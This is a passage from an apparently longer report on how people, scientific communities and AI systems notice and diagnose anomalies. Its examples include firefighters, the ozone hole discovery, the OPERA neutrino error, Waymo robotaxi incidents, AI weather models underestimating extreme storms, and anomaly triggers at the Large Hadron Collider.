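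People can also seem entrenched in a theory when they simply have more evidence for it. Chinn and Brewer (1992), in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, had 54 undergraduates read about the theory that a meteor impact caused a mass extinction. One group read five pages of varied evidence, and the other read only about the iridium. Both then read two pieces of evidence against the theory and an alternative involving volcanoes. The first group still preferred the meteor theory, rating their belief in it at 7.2 out of 10, against 4.3 for volcanoes. The second group switched to volcanoes, rating them 6.1 against 4.5 for the meteor. The first group had better grounds for keeping the theory, so their firmness was not necessarily a failing. Both groups rejected the contrary evidence more often than not, in 57% and 54% of cases respectively.

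### From a surprising card to a failed framework

Kuhn used the playing-card experiment as a simple model of scientific discovery. The resemblance is limited, because the students already had every concept they needed. A red six of spades is a new combination of a familiar colour, number and suit. Similarly, the shorter checkmate obeyed the rules of chess, and anaesthetists learn about blocked tubes in training.

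Time also matters. A student who misreads a card shown for 100 milliseconds has had little chance to gather evidence, whereas astronomers knew about the Mercury anomaly for decades and could check their measurements, argue with colleagues and recalculate. The card errors are therefore weak evidence of how long a scientific community will overlook an anomaly. The chess results probably apply better to science, because those players had unlimited time and used it to re-examine the solution they already had.

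Few experiments directly compare people and AI on the same surprise. ARC-AGI-3 does, but its human baseline comes from first-time players, not experts. The chess problem would be a poor test for a conventional chess program, which would find the three-move mate by checking possible moves but could not notice if its opponent began playing by different rules. A more useful experiment would give biologists the same reversed gene data as the AI agents and count how many biologists reported the conflict.

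## Human experts at work and in the history of science

Researchers who study experts at work can see how experts handle surprises that nobody planned. Unlike experimenters, they don't choose the surprise or know the right response to it.

### A fire that did not behave as expected

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then drew a timeline and went back over every point at which the officer could have acted differently, asking what the officer had noticed and why they had acted as they did. The 32 incidents contained 156 such points.

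The officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, they recognised the situation as typical and did what usually works. Klein and colleagues called this the recognition-primed decision model. An officer who recognises the type of situation knows what to expect and thinks of an action. If there is time, the officer imagines carrying out the action, then goes ahead with it, adjusts it or considers the next idea.

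One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman dangling from a sign support on a highway overpass. Within a minute, he rejected two standard harnesses, because both attach from the front and she was lying face down, and thought of using a firefighter's ladder belt. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, but firefighters on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have worked better.

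Expectations also let an officer notice that a situation is not what it seemed. One captain led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on flames at the back, with little effect. The room was unusually hot and unusually quiet. The captain did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The captain credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues inferred that "the mismatch was the cue", because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

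The captain noticed that something was wrong and acted correctly without diagnosing it. Leaving a building is a sensible response to many different dangers, so he didn't need to know which one he faced. A scientist with a puzzling result rarely has a single response that suits so many possible causes.

The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The captain told it ten years after the fire, and the study contains two versions. In one, the floor collapsed less than a minute after the crew left. In the other, the captain was still inside, asking about a man he thought was missing and calling for another hose, and he escaped through a window. A mismatch prompted a change of plan at only three of the study's 156 decision points, so the study is mostly about recognising familiar situations.

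Retrospective interviews also depend on memory and on people's ability to explain their own thinking. Klein and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They tried to avoid leading the officers by asking first about deliberate comparisons, which they did not find. But they inferred many of the details themselves and did not formally measure whether different coders agreed. The interviews also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because an officer is much more likely to remember leaving just before a floor collapsed than leaving when the floor held.

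### Keeping, extending or replacing a frame

Klein later developed a broader account of how people make sense of events. Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory* dates it to 2006 and credits Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman as co-authors. A frame is a small-scale framework, such as a story, script or map. A fire at a plastics factory, from the 1988 interviews, illustrates the steps:

1. **A few cues suggest a frame.** Smoke was coming from the front of the factory, so the commander assumed a simple fire there.
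2. **The frame selects data.** He aimed the hoses at the source of the smoke and watched its colour. If the water was reaching the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds.
3. **A violated expectation raises doubt.** After about 30 seconds, the smoke had not changed.
4. **The person keeps, elaborates or replaces the frame.** The commander could have kept his frame by deciding that the water needed more time, or elaborated it by supposing that the fire at the front was unusually large. He replaced it, concluding that the fire was deeper inside. When the roof further back felt spongy, he ordered his crew off it.

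Experts and novices go through the same cycles, according to *How Experts Sensemake*, a discussion of the model. Jennifer Phillips and colleagues trained people to understand ambushes and attributed the trainees' improvement to richer knowledge, which gave them a better frame to start from. This agrees with the chess experiments, in which a familiar checkmate misled the strongest players least.

The model is a useful description, but it doesn't specify how much conflicting evidence should lead someone to replace a frame. The model is hard to test because it is consistent with both keeping a frame and replacing it. It also leaves open the problem astronomers faced with Uranus and Mercury, where the same kind of discrepancy required different solutions.

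### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

In 2009 Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for studying errors of intuition. They had expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what is happening or about to happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighting and nursing largely meet both conditions. Long-term political forecasting meets neither, and experienced forecasters do no better at it than people who read newspapers.

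Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease he was predicting.

They count recognising that a situation is anomalous as a mark of real expertise, but distinguish this from judging one's own intuitions, which even experts do poorly. The captain could compare the heat and quiet of the room with hundreds of earlier fires, but he had no similar way to check whether a confident feeling came from experience or from a misleading shortcut. Confidence is a poor guide because it often depends on how well the available information fits together, and weak, repetitive evidence can fit together very well.

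The two conditions seem to help experts more with flagging an unusual case than with diagnosing it. An expert needs long experience of ordinary cases to sense that a new one is different, and stable environments provide that experience. But diagnosing a new kind of failure may require experience that nobody has. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had lost their heat shielding, a situation the firefighters had never had a chance to learn about.

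One of the largest incidents in the 1988 study, a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, was similar. Its scale and problems were new to the local firefighters, who made most of their decisions in groups and eventually called in consultants.

Interviews can also yield knowledge that others can check. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that premature babies had dangerous infections before blood tests showed it, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of signs, some of them new to the medical literature. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, so this evidence is stronger than the captain's single story.

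### Unexpected results in biology laboratories

Scientists have more time than firefighters, and they often meet surprises. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded conversations in leading North American laboratories to see how scientists think and make discoveries. Times Higher Education reports that the project took six years. More than half of the experiments discussed produced unexpected results. In some laboratories the share exceeded 75%, according to a magazine article quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*.

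Most of these surprises did not threaten a theory. Molecular biologists initially blamed the method for nearly nine in ten unexpected results, according to figures that Dunbar and Jonathan Fugelsang later published. They usually began to revise a theory only when follow-up experiments kept producing similar surprises. This is sensible because contaminated samples are much more common than false theories, and repeating the experiment is an easy way to tell them apart.

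But repetition was often not enough. *How real science labs work* (2014), a summary of Dunbar's research, lists three conditions for a major change in thinking. The result must be surprising, the researcher must believe it isn't an error, and colleagues must challenge the researcher's interpretation. Colleagues with different backgrounds were better at challenging interpretations because they could suggest analogies from other areas. In laboratories where everyone had similar training, scientists tended to adjust temperatures and chemical concentrations to make the experiment work.

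By contrast, many psychology experiments report people ignoring results that conflict with their hypotheses, according to Baker (1994), a McGill University student who studied an immunology laboratory. Participants in such experiments usually work alone for an hour or so, while a biologist has to explain an odd result to colleagues who may not share the hypothesis. Dunbar observed a few successful laboratories, so the research can't show how often less successful ones miss something important, or whether mixed backgrounds caused the better reasoning.

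### The ozone hole and the flagged data

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole is often told as a warning about software. In the usual version, NASA's satellite recorded the hole for years, but a computer program discarded the low values as errors, and NASA found them only after British scientists published theirs in May 1985. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, also says that NASA checked its own data only after the British report.

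Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, printed a letter from Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team. The team's program flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, equal to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres thick, as possibly wrong, but did not discard it. No reliable measurement that low had been reported before 1983. McPeters traced the myth that the program discarded the low values to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

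Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, give a technical reason for the flag. The program calculated ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, whose totals ranged from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range. The flag therefore meant that the program's assumptions no longer applied, but it could not show whether the instrument or the atmosphere was responsible.

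NASA processed the data for October 1983 in the summer of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say that staff noticed the jump in flags within hours and analysed it within days. They ruled out a satellite fault and looked for measurements from the ground. The South Pole station had reported about 300 units, a normal value, which made the satellite data seem wrong, but the station's staff had taken their readings at the wrong wavelengths. New South Pole data in October 1984 matched the satellite's, and in December the team submitted a summary to a conference.

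Joseph Farman, who led the British team, remembered it differently. In an interview quoted in a reader comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Farman said that the program had flagged about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. The conference summary supports NASA's account on the main point, since NASA's team submitted it five months before Farman's paper appeared.

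People had been puzzling over low Antarctic ozone readings for decades. In 1956 the British station at Halley Bay reported spring values about 150 units lower than expected. In an account reproduced by the British Antarctic Survey, Gordon Dobson, who designed the instrument, recalled suspecting an observer's mistake or an instrument fault. When the same pattern returned a year later, he realised it was real. The low values were a natural feature of the Antarctic spring, not the ozone hole that appeared later.

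Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls plotting where NASA's program had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. The failures clustered over Antarctica. In 1978, senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without working out what it meant.

Low values alone were therefore not enough to reveal the hole. Bhartia and McPeters point out that satellites had occasionally recorded values around 200 units since 1970. The year-to-year decline in spring ozone was new, and a threshold applied to single readings can't show a decline. Halley had kept a continuous record since the 1950s. By 1984 the spring ozone layer there was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

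Scientists also had little reason to look there, because the prevailing theory predicted that chlorine from industrial chemicals would destroy ozone mainly at an altitude of about 40 kilometres and reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade. Farman and colleagues proposed that chlorine was responsible for the much larger Antarctic loss. Schmidt notes that two other explanations, involving rising air and the solar cycle, remained credible until flights through the region in 1987 provided decisive evidence for chlorine.

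Schmidt blames poor communication between groups more than excessive trust in software. The British team and NASA had both noticed something odd, but neither had the other's evidence. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin of the British team wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites confirmed the low values. That centre did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone forwarded the letter to the one that did. The Halley data were also not in the international archive that NASA used for checking.

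### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Scientists are usually right to doubt an anomaly, although doing so delayed NASA's report on the ozone hole. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, a team of physicists in Italy, announced that neutrinos sent through the earth from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the 730 kilometres, so the neutrinos seemed to be travelling faster than light by about 1 part in 40,000, which relativity does not allow.

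The physicists spent months looking for an error, then asked others to examine the result instead of declaring relativity false. The measurement was about six standard deviations from the expected value, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. But that calculation covered only the errors the team knew about, and an unsuspected fault could shift every measurement in the same direction.

Neutrinos detected in 1987 from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away also counted against the result. If they had been faster than light by the same proportion, they would have arrived about four years before the light. They arrived only a few hours before it, which physicists could explain because light takes longer to escape from an exploding star. The 1987 neutrinos had much lower energies, so someone could still have argued that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light, but that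 would have required another assumption.

OPERA repeated the measurement that autumn with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got nearly the same result. This ruled out an error in the neutrinos' departure time, but the new test used the same timing equipment. In early 2012 the team found a badly connected optical cable, which had delayed a timing signal and made the neutrinos appear early. It also found a clock fault with a smaller effect in the opposite direction. ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own detector, measured neutrinos from the same beam and found no sign that they were faster than light.

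The physicists' doubt was productive because it led to checks that could have shown it to be right or wrong. NASA's team also did the right kind of check when it compared the satellite's readings with a ground station's, but the station's readings were wrong. In both cases, the anomaly alone could not show whether the cause was nature or the equipment. Independent evidence settled the question, and repeating a measurement with the same faulty equipment did not provide that evidence.

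### What happens when a leading scientist dies

A scientific community can also discourage people from questioning its framework. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), whose title alludes to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die. They compared the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar specialities whose leading figures were still alive.

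After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published more, by about 8% on average in an earlier version of the paper. Many of these scientists came from outside the field and drew on different earlier work, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Few of the stars had held positions that let them block rivals directly, such as journal editorships. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge an active leader. Outsiders were also less likely to enter the field when the remaining scientists formed a close-knit group.

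Because the deaths were largely unrelated to the state of the field, this is good evidence that a leading scientist's presence affects who works on a subject. But it doesn't show that the stars defended failed frameworks. A paper may be highly cited because it opens up a useful new topic, and the study did not test whether the newcomers' ideas were closer to the truth.

### Individuals or communities

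Individuals are often good at noticing that something is unusual, as the captain, Dobson, Shanklin and NASA's data staff all did. In the scientific cases, diagnosis depended more on other people, because no single person had all the relevant measurements or thought of all the plausible explanations.

Having more scientists helps a community notice anomalies only if they don't all miss the same ones. Suppose that each of three scientists has a 50% chance of noticing a certain anomaly. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If they share an assumption that makes them all notice it or all miss it, the chance is still 50%. Independent scientists also raise more false alarms as a group. If each raises one in 5% of ordinary cases, at least one of the three will do so in about 14% of them, so the community needs a reliable way to check alarms.

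Rivals and newcomers are valuable because they bring different instruments, records and assumptions. Several copies of one AI model would probably be less independent, since the same training is likely to leave them with the same gaps.

Kahneman and Klein observe that organisations gradually suppress objections as they commit to a plan. They recommend a "premortem", in which team members imagine that the plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why. This makes it easier for them to voice doubts, but they can list only causes they can imagine.

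Communities also need time. After the British paper, scientists took more than two years to establish what was destroying the ozone, while the captain had only minutes to decide whether to leave the house.

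## Driverless cars, weather models and anomaly searches in use

A driverless car in traffic often has only seconds to respond to the unexpected, so its developers have to decide in advance where it may drive and what it should do when it meets something it can't handle.

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developers intend it to drive itself. A domain might include city streets with speed limits up to 45 mph and exclude snow. It resembles Wray and colleagues' design scope, except that it lists only the conditions somebody thought to write down. A car can easily check some of these limits, such as the edge of the mapped area, but checking others depends on recognising what lies ahead.

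On 20 April 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records that the car detected water that might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. On faster roads, the software might slow the car for such water without stopping it. Waymo responded that day by narrowing the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads at times and places where flooding was likely. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on someone predicting the flood.

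### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

A driverless car can also send a request for help to a person when it is unsure. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

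The cars recognised that the traffic lights were out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

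A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If 10 requests arrive per minute, nobody waits long. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 per minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a car that sends a request will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

Each car had flagged the dark signal and usually had a suitable plan, so the main failure was in the response. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. But they depended on few cars needing help at once, and no car could detect from its own junction how many others did. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they would proceed more decisively. A single dark signal might be a local fault or a camera problem, but during a known power cut, more dark signals are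 likely.

Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or how long the cars waited. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, and emphasises the danger of cars losing contact with their remote staff. Both problems may have contributed.

Stopping is an all-purpose response, like the fire captain's order to leave the house, but the order got the crew away from the danger, while a stopped car stays in the road. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Hundreds of stopped cars would be a much worse problem during an earthquake or a fire. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over, and returned them to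 their depots in waves.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway incidents of 2026 are harder to classify. On 9 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car came up behind police who were holding back traffic, tried to overtake them, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

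Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. A passenger on a ride that month told ABC7 Los Angeles that the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026).

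The Phoenix cars failed to flag the closures. Waymo said that in the May events the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that gave other hazards too much priority could have recognised the closure and driven into it anyway. New software addressed both possible causes by improving recognition of construction zones, giving a higher priority to avoiding them, and lowering speeds whenever a car detected that it might be in one. Every Waymo driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

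Even so, Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. It released another update on 6 November, three days before the cars entered the closure near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that recognition was at least part of the problem in November. But the description fits both a car that missed the cones altogether, which would be a failure to flag, and a car that saw them but misjudged which lane they closed, which would be a misdiagnosis.

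| Event | Did the car flag it? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals, December 2025 | Yes | Remote staff could not answer fast enough |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | No | The cars did not recognise the signs |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | The car slowed but did not stop |
| Bay Area construction, May 2026 | Unclear | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Route 101 closure, November 2026 | Unclear | Probably recognition |

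Waymo's software already had categories for dark signals, flooded roads and construction zones, so none of these events required a new concept. The lane-following system, in contrast, had no feature for snow.

A second recall in November concerned police and others directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Presumably the software stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of view. If so, the car needed to retain information it could no longer detect, like Yamin and colleagues' agents at the fork.

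Waymo finished the software fix for hand signals on 6 November but still had no fix for closed lanes at the end of the month. It withdrew its cars from freeways in every market, although California's order applied only in that state. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year. As with the flood, Waymo reduced its operational design domain as an interim measure.

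### What crash figures and incident reports leave out

None of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused a collision or an injury. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

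This figure is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations, because ordinary driving dominates the average. Suppose that 1 mile in 10,000 is unusual, and that human drivers have one injury crash per million ordinary miles and ten per million unusual ones. A car that had 82% fewer crashes than human drivers on ordinary miles, but ten times as many on unusual ones, would still have 81% fewer overall. A car can therefore be much safer than a person on average even if it is worse at noticing when its assumptions fail. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may well be safer than people in unusual situations too.

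Incident reports have the opposite weakness, because usually nobody files one when a car notices something odd and handles it well. Waymo counted 11 entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. That is a failure rate of 0.1% if its cars met 11,000 closures in that time, but 10% if they met 110. The reports don't give the number of closures or how often human drivers make the same mistake. They also omit most false alarms, such as a car slowing down for a harmless puddle. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals is a rare count of successes, and the company published it only because the day had gone badly.

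The reports also can't show whether an update worked. Federal investigators are examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, and most of the violations came after a software update that was supposed to prevent them. That is a bad sign, but the update could still have reduced the rate of violations if the cars were encountering many more stopped buses by then.

### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

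Dark traffic lights produced an alarm, but a weather model can fail without producing one. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues showed this in 2025 with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. Conventional forecasting programs solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water, while FourCastNet learns from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over a few hours. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as the input for the next.

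The researchers trained separate versions of the model on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version received all the data, and another received no data containing tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, which have sustained winds of at least 178 km/h. For two more versions, they removed these storms from only one region, the North Atlantic for one version and the western Pacific for the other. They then tested every version on storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, with sustained winds of at least 252 km/h.

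All the versions forecast global weather about equally well. But the version trained on no strong cyclones from anywhere in the world consistently forecast the Category 5 storms as too weak, typically about Category 2. A Category 5 wind of 260 km/h pushes on a wall about two and a half times as hard as a typical Category 2 wind of 165 km/h, because the force grows with the square of the wind's speed.

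The versions trained without strong storms from one ocean basin did better. They had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned about such storms from other basins. This surprised the researchers, because the model's inputs implicitly include location, so it could have learned separate patterns for each region. FourCastNet could therefore partly apply what it had learned to a new place, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. In Wray and colleagues' terms, both tests used familiar features, but a strong storm in a new basin is a new combination of them, while a storm stronger than any in training has a value outside the training range.

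If a model underestimates a storm and forecasts a Category 2, checking the output would not reveal the error, because every wind speed and pressure in the forecast lies within the range of the training data. Checking the input may not help either. A hurricane often starts as a weak storm, so the weather at the start of the forecast may still resemble the training data, and the model does not predict the unfamiliar conditions that develop later.

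Forecasters often judge confidence by running a model many times from slightly different starting points and seeing how far the results diverge. If the model can't produce a storm above Category 2, all the runs will stay below that level, and their agreement will make the forecast look more certain than it is. The coin-watcher who considered only two wrong hypotheses had the same problem. Overall accuracy scores don't reveal it either, because the most violent part of a hurricane might cover a circle with a radius of 100 kilometres, about 0.006% of the earth's surface.

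The experiment covered only one fairly old model, but Sun and colleagues expect similar results from other models because those models learn in similar ways. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues found supporting evidence in 2025, without removing any training data. They tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three leading AI models of the time, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The European weather centre's conventional model did better at nearly all forecast lengths, and the AI models' errors were larger the further the weather exceeded the old record.

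This supports the structural account, at least for extrapolation. A conventional model's equations still apply to a record-breaking storm, although the model can be wrong in other ways because it has to approximate clouds and other small-scale processes. A forecaster who runs both kinds of model can treat a large disagreement between them as a warning. Sun and colleagues also suggest using conventional models to simulate extreme storms and adding the results to the AI's training data. The AI would then learn from storms that have never happened, though the simulated storms would be only as accurate as the equations behind them.

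### Choosing which collisions to keep

Particle physicists want alarms for things that their theory doesn't predict. The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, produces 40 million proton collisions a second, far too many to store. Electronic systems called triggers decide within microseconds which ones to keep. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) stresses that later analysis can't recover information lost at this stage. An ordinary trigger selects for something specific, such as an energetic muon, so it discards the evidence if a new particle leaves traces that nobody thought to look for.

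CMS, one of the collider's two large general-purpose experiments, introduced anomaly triggers in 2024 to reduce this risk. One of them, AXOL1TL, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each collision into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. It learns from a random sample of collisions, nearly all of them ordinary, and training pushes their compressed values μ towards zero. To save time, the trigger skips the rebuilding and calculates

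score = μ₁² + μ₂² + μ₃² + …

If each collision were compressed to only two values, one with values of 0.3 and −0.5 would score 0.34, and one with values of 2 and −3 would score 13. A second trigger, CICADA, treats the energy deposited around the detector as an image and estimates how poorly an autoencoder would reconstruct it, so its score, like the first, indicates how familiar the collision is.

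Physicists set the threshold according to how many collisions they can store. A trigger limited to keeping 400 collisions a second can flag only 1 in 100,000. If a new particle appeared once a minute and the trigger caught it every time, it would still be only 1 of every 24,000 flagged collisions. Most collisions with high scores are ordinary ones that produce unusually many particles.

Grosso and colleagues explain that physicists look for a statistically significant deviation from the distribution that current theory predicts, such as too many collisions at one particular mass. A single strange collision is therefore not a discovery. People choose the inputs and the threshold, decide which distributions to examine, and estimate what known physics would produce. They also have to rule out equipment problems, because a network can respond to a drifting calibration instead of a particle. Software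 helps with many of these steps, but a person would still have to explain any excess that remained after them.

So far these methods have not led to a confirmed new particle. In 2023 ATLAS, the other large experiment, published a search that used an autoencoder on collisions it had already stored. The largest excess was 2.9 standard deviations, among collisions that produced a muon and a jet (a spray of particles). Chance alone produces an excess that large in about 1 place in 540, and the search covered many places. There may have been no new particle to find, or a new particle's collisions may have looked too ordinary to get a high score.

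### Searching the Hubble archive

Recent searches of telescope archives have found many more anomalies. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency used a program called AnomalyMatch to search nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. The program took two to three days, while a person looking at one image a second without a break would need more than three years.

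In AnomalyMatch, a person first labels a few images as interesting or ordinary, and a network learns from these and from many unlabelled images. The network then scores each image by how likely it is to be interesting. The person checks some of the highest-scoring images and corrects the labels, and the network trains again. Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorems assume instead that the learner never sees an example of what it is supposed to find.

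O'Ryan and Gómez examined the top-ranked images themselves and confirmed more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of them previously undocumented. The new finds included 417 merging or interacting galaxies, 86 possible gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them), and 18 "jellyfish" galaxies trailing streams of gas. The search was useful, but nobody knows how many unusual objects it missed, because nobody has looked through the low-scoring images.

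Most of the finds were rare examples of known types, so they fell within astronomers' existing framework. Several dozen objects fitted no existing class, and astronomers still have to work out whether any of them is a new kind of object or a familiar one seen from an odd angle.
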